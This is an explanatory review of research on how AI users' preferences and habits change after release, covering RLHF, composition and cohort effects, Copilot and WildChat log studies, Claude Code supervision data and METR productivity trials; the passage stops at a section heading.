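# Learning what users want from AI systems by observing them repeatedly after release

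## What preferences are and why a single measurement goes out of date

Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems need to know what their users want, and they do most of the asking before release. Preference elicitation is any procedure that gets people to reveal what they want, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a survey question. The results shape how the system behaves, but they describe what people wanted when they were asked. After release, users learn what the system can do and bring it different work, new users join, and the developer often replaces the system under the same name. Some researchers therefore observe users repeatedly over weeks or years. Comparing what people wanted at two dates is hard because several things usually change at once.

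### How developers collect preferences before release

Paid or volunteer annotators can score a single answer, say from 0 to 100, or pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers can survey people about how an assistant should behave in general. They can also run a small A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions of a product, and observe what users do without asking them anything. A rating depends on a scale that the rater has to keep in mind. Choosing between two answers doesn't require a scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer was good.

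Pairwise choices are the usual material for preference fine-tuning, the further training of a model on people's judgments of which answers are better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formulation each answer x has a score r(x), and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

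P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If both answers have the same score, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. After that, the scores don't change unless the developer collects new judgments, so the preferences annotators had in March still influence the model in December.

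According to Ghafouri and colleagues, this procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the choices of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, also object to the timing. Annotators judge an answer immediately, before anyone has acted on it, checked its claims or lived with the result. Someone who asks for a cheap place to spend the summer can tell at once whether the reply is clear and friendly, but finds out whether the advice was sound only when booking or on the trip.

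### Stated preferences, behaviour and welfare

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A behavioural preference, which economists call a "revealed" preference, is what their choices suggest they want, such as whether they keep, edit or abandon an answer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with both. People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can affect their answers. People also make choices with limited time and knowledge, and an observer who sees only those choices cannot work out both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it without assuming something about one or the other. A record that a user kept an answer does not show whether they checked it carefully or pasted it into a document unread.

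Welfare, or how well a person's life actually goes, is distinct from what that person prefers. Some theorists try to identify it through idealised preferences, the ones a person would have after reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already expresses a preference about how to decide, and that some people feel their true wants emerge in the more emotional parts of life.

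Using a system can also change what people choose without making them better off. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. This happened even among people who had not chosen the AI initially, for whom the support was no better. A developer who looked only at choices would mistake this for growing satisfaction. Participants made the later choice immediately after the conversation, so the researchers then ran a month-long study.

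### Five things that can differ between two measurements

Suppose a developer measures satisfaction with an assistant in January and again in July, and the figure falls. The assistant itself may have changed, since vendors update models without changing the product name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT, which found that the two behaved differently on several tasks.

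Users' knowledge of the system changes too. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 people for three weeks as they used an AI workflow for science communication. Participants took 4.27 sessions, or about an hour and a half of use, to become familiar with it. They then rated its usefulness 12.1% higher, mainly because they had learned to customise the prompts. Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of such a rise precisely, but a one-session test would have missed it.

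Users' tasks also change. A person who began by asking for film trivia may now be drafting contracts. The same model gives worse answers to harder requests, so its ratings can drop even if the user's preferences haven't changed. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that over months a person's larger goals shift with age, personality and circumstances, while existing training methods mostly target fixed preferences.

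The mix of users changes as people arrive and leave. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that most of the change in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot came from newcomers who differed from earlier users. People's standards can also change. Each person has an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before they find it good enough, and this threshold may rise as people get used to better systems. Chen and colleagues found that voters judged unchanged models more harshly over time.

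Developers need to know which of these caused the fall. They could spend months trying to repair something that isn't broken if they mistake a higher threshold for a fault, or leave a real fault in place if they blame every complaint on fussy users.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, make the general case for following users over time. They argue that a single session can miss how novelty makes a tool seem better, how people learn to use it, how they customise or repurpose it, and whether they keep using it. Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned with harm. Ten references to depressive thoughts in one conversation may be curiosity, but the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may point to someone in danger, and only the dates distinguish the cases. Both groups argue for a method and offer no new measurements. Long and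 colleagues also list practical difficulties, including recruiting and retaining participants and having to fix bugs during the study, which changes the system that participants are judging.

### What each kind of record can separate

An interaction log is a stored record of users' requests, the system's responses and what users did next. It covers ordinary use on a large scale. If the log has reliable account identifiers, researchers can follow one person over time and measure within-user change, the difference between that person's earlier and later behaviour or judgments. Without identifiers, they can compute only averages across users. In either case the log doesn't record motives, so researchers can't tell whether a user who stops after one answer got what they came for or gave up. Companies also keep most logs private, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so outsiders can rarely check the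 results.

Community traces are public records that users leave unprompted, such as forum posts, reviews and bug reports. They can reveal faults that surveys don't cover, and their timestamps help to date a sudden event. They are poor evidence of how many people a fault affects, because posters are self-selected and a surge of complaints can come from a worse system, a larger user base or one thread that caught attention.

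A panel is a group of the same people measured at two or more dates. It shows directly how each user changes and keeps newcomers out of the comparison. However, some participants drop out over time, and this attrition biases the result when those who leave differ from those who stay. People who know that researchers are logging their conversations may also behave differently. Even a perfect panel can't separate the effects of users learning, the system changing and users' standards rising, since all three happen to the same person over the same months.

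In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same questions to a fresh sample of people at each date. The samples can include newcomers, and nobody has to be interviewed twice, so the method works well for finding out what users as a whole want now. However, it cannot show whether any individual changed. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) traces this point to the demographer Norman Ryder, who observed in 1965 that a society can change massively even if no individual in it does.

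Researchers can improve on all four by fixing part of the study in advance. If people judge a frozen model, one that does not change during the study, an update cannot explain the trend. Giving people the same task at each date removes the drift toward harder work. Random assignment goes further, because the two groups differ only by chance and are studied over the same months, so a gap between them points to the version each received. However, Mitchell and colleagues observe that such trials typically run for weeks and require people to use a system on a schedule they did not choose.

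### When the average moves more than the people

A small calculation shows how much the mix of users can matter. An assistant has 100 early users, and 20% of their requests are complex. Six months later the same 100 people send 22% complex requests, and 300 newcomers have joined who send 32%. If everyone sends equally many requests, the new average is

(100 × 22% + 300 × 32%) / 400 = 29.5%

The average has risen by 9.5 points. Two of those points are the within-user change, the rise among early users. The other 7.5 are a composition effect, a change in an average that arises because different people or tasks enter the count. Newcomers make up three quarters of users and their average is 10 points above the early group's, and three quarters of 10 is 7.5. A developer who saw only the two averages would conclude that users had begun sending complex requests almost 50% more often, when early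 users had barely changed. The result also depends on how many requests each group sends. If each newcomer sent twice as many as each early user, the overall share would be 30.6%, with each person's own share of complex requests unchanged.

Users leaving can have the same effect. Suppose complex requests make up 10% of what half of a group sends and 30% of what the other half sends, for an average of 20%. If the first half loses interest and leaves, the average rises to 30% even though no user has learned anything.

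*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found both patterns on the discussion site Reddit, in more than a billion comments and 114 million other posts from 2007 to 2014. Users who had been on the site longer posted more on average because less active users had left early; people arrived about as active as they would ever be. Average comment length fell over the years, yet within every cohort, meaning users who started in the same period, the comments of those who stayed grew longer after an initial drop. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments. A composition effect can therefore reverse the direction of a trend as well as exaggerate it.

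### Date, arrival date and tenure

Splitting users into cohorts deals with the example above, but it runs into a limit that no amount of data removes. Three clocks run for every user: the calendar date, the date they arrived, and their tenure, which is how long they have been using the system. Any two fix the third, since

tenure = date − arrival date

Demographers and epidemiologists have long struggled with the same identity in the form age = period − cohort, where period is the year of measurement and cohort the year of birth. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, shows what follows from it. Suppose the percentage of answers that users reject depends on all three clocks, each counted in months:

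rejections = constant + a × tenure + b × date + c × arrival date

Putting "date − arrival date" in place of tenure turns this into

rejections = constant + (a + b) × date + (c − a) × arrival date

The data can determine a + b and c − a, but not a, b and c separately, because adding the same amount to a and c and subtracting it from b leaves every prediction unchanged.

Bell's illustration applies here too. Let a, b and c all equal 1. In month 3, a user who arrived in month 0 has a tenure of 3 and is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points above the constant, while a user who arrived in month 2 has a tenure of 1 and is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 points above it. If only the calendar mattered, at 2 points a month, both users would again be 6 points above the constant. The records would be identical under either account. In the first, people become more demanding with experience and newcomers arrive more demanding than their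 predecessors. In the second, neither is true and something is affecting everyone at once, perhaps a system that gets steadily worse.

Panels have this problem too. As Fosse and Winship explain for age, following a single cohort gives the sum of the tenure and date effects (a + b), and comparing old and new users on one day gives the tenure effect minus the arrival effect (a − c).

This problem affects only linear trends. A jump in rejections across every cohort on the day of an update can be attributed to the date, and a dip in every cohort's second week of use can be attributed to tenure. Fosse and Winship also recommend setting bounds. If the panel slope is 2 points a month, and there is good reason to think that neither experience nor the passage of time makes users less demanding, each effect lies between 0 and 2 points a month. Researchers can also measure the suspected cause directly.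 Chen and colleagues, for instance, count how many votes a person has already cast, which varies among people who arrived on the same day.

### Are there settled preferences to measure?

All this assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks, which many psychologists doubt. They think people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, and that they may pick one option in a direct choice yet rate the other higher. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that were barely related.

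Judgments of AI answers are similarly unstable. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They were looking for inconsistent scores, so this example shows how much a rating can vary but not how often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives better evidence of frequency. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers dropped them from later tests. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, but even at the top of that range, about one judgment in five changes within days. Anyone who repeats a comparison after six months therefore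 needs a short-term repeat as a baseline, to distinguish real changes in preference from ordinary inconsistency.

Defenders of current practice reply that random inconsistency averages out over many judgments, and that existing training methods work well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable views where one answer is clearly better, but they object that the errors lean in one direction. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. They leave open whether correcting for this would produce a better model.

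The strongest evidence for stability concerns broader wishes. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that the description still represented their preferences. This figure probably overstates stability somewhat, because agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them afresh, and people who had lost interest in AI may not have come back. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Stable broad wishes are also compatible with changing judgments of particular answers. A person can want an assistant to be accurate and brief for two years, yet change their mind during that time about which answers are accurate enough and how short is too short. A developer could reasonably ask about the general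 wish once and revisit it rarely, but would need to ask again about particular answers.

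## Microsoft Copilot and WildChat logs: steady habits in a changing population

Hicke and Tomlinson attributed most of the change in Bing Copilot use to newcomers after comparing two samples from the same interaction log. One followed individuals through their history with the chatbot, and the other showed what users as a whole did each day.

### Two samples from one log

The log covered English-language conversations from January to September 2024 but did not mark anyone's first conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore dropped everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, and treated people who first appeared from 1 April onward as new. Some of these people were probably occasional users returning after a gap. This is more likely for those who appeared in April, after three months without a logged conversation, than for those who appeared in September, after eight.

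For the population sample, the researchers drew about 1,000 conversations at random from each day between 1 April and 30 September, 175,061 in all. For the user sample, they needed complete histories. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so nearly everyone in a simple random sample would have had too short a history to study. The researchers instead picked about 250 people who had been active on exactly one day, another 250 active on two days, and so on up to 49 days, plus 250 active on 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. Heavy users are far more common in this sample than among Copilot users overall, so the researchers report separate results for light users (active on 1–10 days), middle users (11–25 days) and heavy users (26 days or more).

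To measure how individual users changed, the researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. For someone active on 40 days, they compared days 1–10 with days 31–40. They excluded people with fewer than four active days and ignored any active days after a person's fiftieth. They then used a paired test, which compares each person with themselves, to check whether the average difference in each group was bigger than chance would produce.

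### Large changes in the population, small ones in individuals

Over the six months, the population moved from simple requests toward more complex ones. The table shows the share of conversations with each purpose.

| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
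| Reaching a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The average length of users' sentences, the study's measure of message complexity, also rose to about 1.5 times its starting level, as did the number of messages users sent per conversation.

Individuals changed much less. Between the first and last quarters of a person's history, message complexity rose by 6–10% and the rate of completed tasks by 0–2%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the corresponding population changes were about three times as large. (The 1.5-fold rise is larger because it compares the two ends of the period rather than quarterly averages.) Messages per conversation rose in the population but fell over time among middle users. Light users' purposes did not change significantly, while heavy users asked for generated text somewhat more often.

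The clearest change within individuals was that they brought fewer different purposes and subjects to Copilot. The number fell by roughly 10–30% from the first quarter to the last in all three groups. Hicke and Tomlinson interpret this as users moving from exploring what the chatbot can do to reusing what they had found. However, the number of different tasks also depends on how many conversations a person has, so part of the fall could come from people using Copilot less on each active day.

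These averages can also hide individual changes that cancel out. If half of a group began writing sentences 20% longer and the other half 20% shorter, the group average would hardly change. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this possibility. Their tests show only that users did not change much in a common direction.

### Tracing the trend to newcomers

Individual users' habits stayed steady while the population's behavior changed, which suggests a composition effect, meaning that the mix of users changed. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by taking people who were active on only one to four days and grouping them by when they arrived. The differences between earlier and later arrivals followed the population trend. These people had little time to learn, so experience with Copilot cannot explain why the later arrivals behaved differently.

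The design may still exaggerate how much the newcomers differed. The log ends on 30 September, so someone who arrived in late September and went on to become a heavy user counts as active on only one to four days. Heavy users write more complex messages from the start, so a few of them among the late arrivals would raise that group's average even if the same kinds of people were joining as before. The population sample has a related problem because it leaves out everyone who used Copilot before April. It starts with only apparent first-timers, but by September it also includes heavy users who arrived over the summer and stayed, which would raise the average too. Some of the change credited to new arrivals may therefore come from who stayed, though neither problem is evidence that individuals learned more than they appeared to.

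Because date, arrival date and tenure overlap, another explanation is also possible. Microsoft might have improved Copilot, leading everyone to try more complex tasks, while each person's enthusiasm faded and reduced the complexity of their tasks by the same amount. The newcomer explanation is more plausible, because it would be quite a coincidence for these effects to cancel out on several measures at once, but they could easily have partly cancelled.

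New users do not explain every such trend. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to paid work grew from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later. When they split users by sign-up date, the share rose within every cohort, and the earliest cohort followed the overall trend closely. They conclude that changing use within cohorts accounts for most of the shift. A cohort's trend can still differ from changes in its users' habits, because the data cover only consumer accounts. If an employer bought ChatGPT for its staff and they moved their work there, the share of work messages in their cohort would fall even if they used ChatGPT for work as much as before.

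People also use the two products for different purposes, and how they use either one doesn't reliably predict how they use a third. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that work accounts for 82–89% of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which Microsoft sells to companies alongside its office software.

### Light and heavy users differ from the start

The differences between light and heavy Copilot users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Programming made up 8.9% of heavy users' conversations and 5.1% of light users', while travel made up 1.2% of heavy users' conversations and 3.2% of light users'. Heavy users also appeared to complete more of their tasks. The gap in completion rates was widest for summarising, at 19 percentage points, and was under four points for looking up facts.

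In the individual histories, people who became heavy Copilot users already behaved differently in their first conversations. This contradicts what these figures might suggest on their own, that people get better at using Copilot with practice. Training light users to imitate heavy ones might therefore help less than a company hopes, because the two groups may have different work to do.

Some of the difference between early and late arrivals on Copilot could come from learning on other chatbots, which Microsoft's log could not record. A person who arrived in September 2024 may have spent the previous year using ChatGPT, so tenure on Copilot is not a reliable measure of experience with chatbots.

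### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

Hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many to read, and users have not agreed to let researchers browse them. Automatic filters removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar details before Hicke and Tomlinson received the Copilot data. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then assigned each conversation one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects, and judged whether the user's task was completed. The researchers analysed files containing only these labels and measures such as sentence length, and they published only averages over more than 200 users. Chatterji and colleagues used a similar process at OpenAI, in which one program stripped out identifying details, a model classified each message using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher saw the text.

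Researchers cannot check a label against the private conversation it describes, so both teams tested labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a different chatbot. A model that labels WildChat conversations well may do worse on Copilot's, because people use the two chatbots differently.

For purposes and subjects, Hicke and Tomlinson adapted instructions from earlier work in which a model's labels had agreed reasonably well with people's. The "completed" label was much less reliable. The two researchers separately judged a set of 300 WildChat conversations, skipping some that were not in English, and agreed on 62% of them. Both chose "completed" so often that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

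kappa = (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.25

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the chatbot offering to help. One researcher tended to count these as completed, and the other did not.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included equal numbers of conversations with each label. They estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations in WildChat's natural mix, where most tasks count as completed. Even so, they treat the label mainly as a sign of how concrete a request was. The wide gap in completed summaries may therefore mean only that heavy users state more clearly what they want summarised. Random labelling errors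 make real changes look smaller, so the small rise within individuals is weak evidence that people got no better at obtaining what they wanted. The finding on sentence length is firmer because software can measure length directly.

### WildChat's unusual users

Microsoft cannot release the Copilot conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, where others can check it. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built this collection, described in *WildChat* (2024), by offering free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users needed no account, but they had to accept terms of use and then confirm in a second window that their data might be published. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details from the first release, which held about a million conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points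 out that some users still revealed sensitive information about themselves.

Without accounts, the only way to follow a person is through their network address. Zhao and colleagues replaced each address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address without revealing it. Hicke and Tomlinson treated each hash as a user, so someone who switches from home broadband to a phone network counts as two users, and colleagues who share an office connection count as one. To reduce the number of hashes that combine several people, they removed those linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This excluded 677,000 conversations. One person can still be split across several hashes, which can make a heavy user look like several light ones. This may partly explain why light and heavy users differ so little in WildChat.

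Zhao and colleagues had warned that their users probably came mostly from the IT world, and light users' tasks did differ greatly between WildChat and Copilot. Programming accounted for 14.5% of these users' conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing for 21.6% and 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users, but this does not mean that WildChat users came back often. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) calculated that nearly 95% of users in the enlarged WildChat collection had only one conversation.

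Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of that enlarged collection consisted of requests whose first 500 characters matched those of at least 99 others, which suggests that programs sent them in bulk. Most of these requests came after August 2024, so the researchers excluded all data from after that month.

In the part of WildChat they kept, several trends ran opposite to Copilot's. Gathering information fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of conversations, and light and middle users tried a wider range of tasks over time. Developers who train or test models on WildChat should not assume that it represents typical users. In both datasets, though, individuals usually changed much less than the population.

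### Phrasing settles within a few conversations

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used WildChat to study how people word their requests. They followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 conversations, analyzing only the first message of each conversation. To separate the wording from the task, they used a method from their earlier *Show or Tell?* (2026), in which a language model splits a message into the task, any background material, any role the chatbot should play, and the remaining words that connect these parts. In "Can you help me to write a poem?", the task is "write a poem" and the phrasing is "Can you help me to".

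They then converted each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts received similar lists, and counted a phrasing as new if it was far enough from everything the same person had written before. Among longer-term users, the average number of different phrasings after i conversations closely followed

phrasings ≈ 1.004 × log(i + 0.768) + 0.450

while the number of different tasks followed

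tasks ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

The formulas give about two phrasings and four tasks after five conversations, and between three and four phrasings and about fourteen tasks after twenty. People kept bringing new tasks to the chatbot but had largely settled how to ask within three to five conversations. Different people settled on different wordings, which counts against the idea that everyone was discovering one best way to ask. Because this method compares each person with their own past, it also detects stability that a group average could miss.

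The two studies count differently, so the growing number of tasks need not conflict with the narrowing on Copilot. If a person asks for a summary of a new report each day, Zhu and colleagues count a new task each time, while all the requests fall under one of Hicke and Tomlinson's nine purposes.

Users also tended to reuse their early wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early attempts shape later habits, though they acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. They tried to account for some people being more polite than others by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model. However, whether someone wrote "please" early on is a fixed fact about that user, so the model cannot reliably distinguish a habit formed in those conversations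 from one the person already had.

The way people write prompts can change overall even if each user's habits stay the same. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that left the requested action unstated was 14.9 percentage points higher in the later sample. Šekrst and Karlić think users learned how much the system could infer. They may be right, but their samples are a repeated cross-section, which doesn't track the same users over time, and newcomers who wrote that way from the start would produce the same result.

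### Does a steady habit reveal a preference?

A developer can infer a preference from someone using a chatbot in the same way for months only if that person knew what else the system could do. Zhu and colleagues point out that chatbots return something plausible for almost any wording, so users get little indication that a different request would have worked better. Someone who receives a mediocre summary may assume it is the best the system can produce. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing", and in a log it can look the same as satisfaction. WildChat contains no ratings to help tell them apart.

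Some evidence suggests that habits depend on circumstances. Zhu and colleagues examined 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 through WildChat and then tried the newer GPT-4. Their phrasing had become repetitive, but after the switch it varied about as much as a beginner's. These people chose to switch, so they may have been unusually curious. Still, they would have had little reason to change their phrasing for a new model if the old phrasing had been exactly what they wanted.

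Karnam and colleagues found larger changes among 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories, some going back to 2022. The average variety of topics per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to 1.7 by mid-2025, on an index that increases as people spread their conversations over more topics. Yet the share of their messages that addressed ChatGPT somewhat like a person, with words such as "you" or "please", stayed between 20% and 30%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' account, in which people bring new tasks but word them in familiar ways. Participants needed at least 100 conversations to qualify, so the study leaves out people who tried ChatGPT briefly and gave up. The monthly averages also include people who joined at different times, so later joiners could account for part of the rise. Even so, six months of little change on Copilot in 2024 are not enough to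 show that people's uses are fixed, particularly now that they give longer tasks to coding agents.

People may keep a steady habit because it suits them or because they don't know the alternatives, and the two cases call for different responses. Hicke and Tomlinson recommend that developers actively help users break out of their habits, which makes sense if users don't know the alternatives. Satisfied users will find prompts to change a nuisance, and Zhu and colleagues agree that some routines are best left alone. A developer could distinguish the two cases with an A/B test that shows a random half of long-standing users a way of working they haven't tried, then compares what both halves are doing a month later. If people try the alternative and return to their old routine, the routine probably suits them. If many keep using the alternative, they had stuck to their old routine partly because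 they didn't know about it.

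## Coding assistants: usage logs, repeated trials and yearly surveys

Many software developers now hand whole tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run programs by itself, and then decide how closely to watch it. Anthropic studies this in the logs of its own agent. The nonprofit research organisation METR times developers working with and without AI, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The three sources cover different people, and in each it is hard to keep track of who is in the sample.

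### How users supervise Claude Code

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code, its coding agent, asked the user by default to approve each action. Users could instead turn on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how both habits vary with the number of sessions a person has had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

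People did not interrupt the agent less as they gained experience, which suggests that experience does more than increase their trust. Anthropic's explanation is that they change how they supervise it. Newcomers who see every step in advance can reject a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Not every interruption is a complaint. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

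Anthropic also gives explanations that don't involve growing trust. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Everyone also started with manual approval, so some people who wanted automatic approval from the first day may have taken a while to switch it on. Their recorded behaviour would then have changed without any change in what they wanted.

Users may not have been checking much when they approved requests manually. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. This would be habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly. A user who has been clicking "yes" without reading loses very little when the requests stop. But most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all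 of them. Anthropic has since made auto mode, its alternative to manual review, the default on several plans. Later approval figures will therefore partly reflect how many people keep the default, so they can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier trend.

### Learning or attrition?

The figures for 50 and 750 sessions describe different groups of people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. A person who used Claude Code twice a week could contribute only to the early part of the curve. If the heaviest users had approved everything automatically in 40% of their sessions from the start, the average would still have risen as lighter users dropped out of the count. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar pattern on Copilot, where heavy users already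 behaved differently in their first conversations.

Anthropic also improved the product and released newer models between a user's first session and their 750th, so the rise in automatic approval may come from a combination of experience, attrition and a better agent. Because Anthropic can link each user's sessions, it could compare the first 50 and last 50 sessions of only those users who reached 750. That would remove the effect of attrition, but not the effect of improvements to the agent.

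Changes in the mix of users may also have affected how long the agent worked without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suspects that the new users contributed to the fall, along with people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, so the longest turns are not representative of ordinary use.

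Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using conversations with Claude from 5 to 12 February 2026. Long-standing users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response, which Anthropic attributes to habits and strategies they had developed. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the sample held a million conversations, "long-standing" meant six months or more, and these users succeeded about 10% more often. The gap remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, model, country and use case, so easier kinds of task or a better model don't fully explain it.

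Those adjustments cannot account for people who had already left. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, so that the average is 65%. Disappointed users are more likely to quit. After six months, 30% of the first half and 75% of the second half remain. If everyone has equally many conversations, the average among those who stayed is

(0.30 × 50% + 0.75 × 80%) / (0.30 + 0.75) ≈ 71.4%

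That is 10% higher than 65%, without any learning. The difference in quitting is steep, so attrition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain a good part of it. Early adopters may also have been more skilled than the people who joined later, and a single week of data cannot separate that from learning.

More data of the same kind would not help much. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but they came from about 235,000 people, who averaged fewer than two sessions each. A sample like that can describe a large population well while containing almost no records of the same person over time.

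### METR's trials and the developers who stayed away

Logs also can't show how long a task would have taken without AI. METR tested this in its first trial, from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

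The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised METR's researchers too. The study covered sixteen developers using the tools of early 2025, so it's a poor guide to how agents affect developers' speed now. It's still a good reason to be careful with self-reports, because these developers had just finished the work and were wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

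METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger pool of developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) explains why it considers the resulting data unreliable. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, results from the remaining sample would understate how useful it is.

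To see how large this bias can be, imagine that AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing. The true average saving is 20%. If three quarters of the first group refuse to take part and everyone in the second group agrees, the average among participants is

(0.25 × 40% + 1 × 0%) / (0.25 + 1) = 8%

Assigning the tasks at random makes the comparison fair among the people who take part, but it doesn't fix this problem because METR cannot assign tasks to people who stay away.

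The calculation assumes that developers who refuse actually benefit more. They decide based on their beliefs, and the first trial showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong. But developers can be too optimistic on average and still know roughly which of them benefit more, so METR's view that its estimate is too low is reasonable. METR also thinks that lower pay changed who signed up.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called the trial "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some posts nevertheless claimed that the new study had found an 18% productivity gain. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rejects this claim because METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable figure.

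METR also asked technical workers in early 2026 how much AI increased the value of their work. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a chart that puts their answers at 1.6 to 2.1 times. This doesn't contradict the trials, because work can become more valuable without getting faster. But the workers, like the sixteen developers, were judging their own output, so their answers are better evidence of how much they like the tools than of how much they produce.

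### Does refusing to work without AI show a changed preference?

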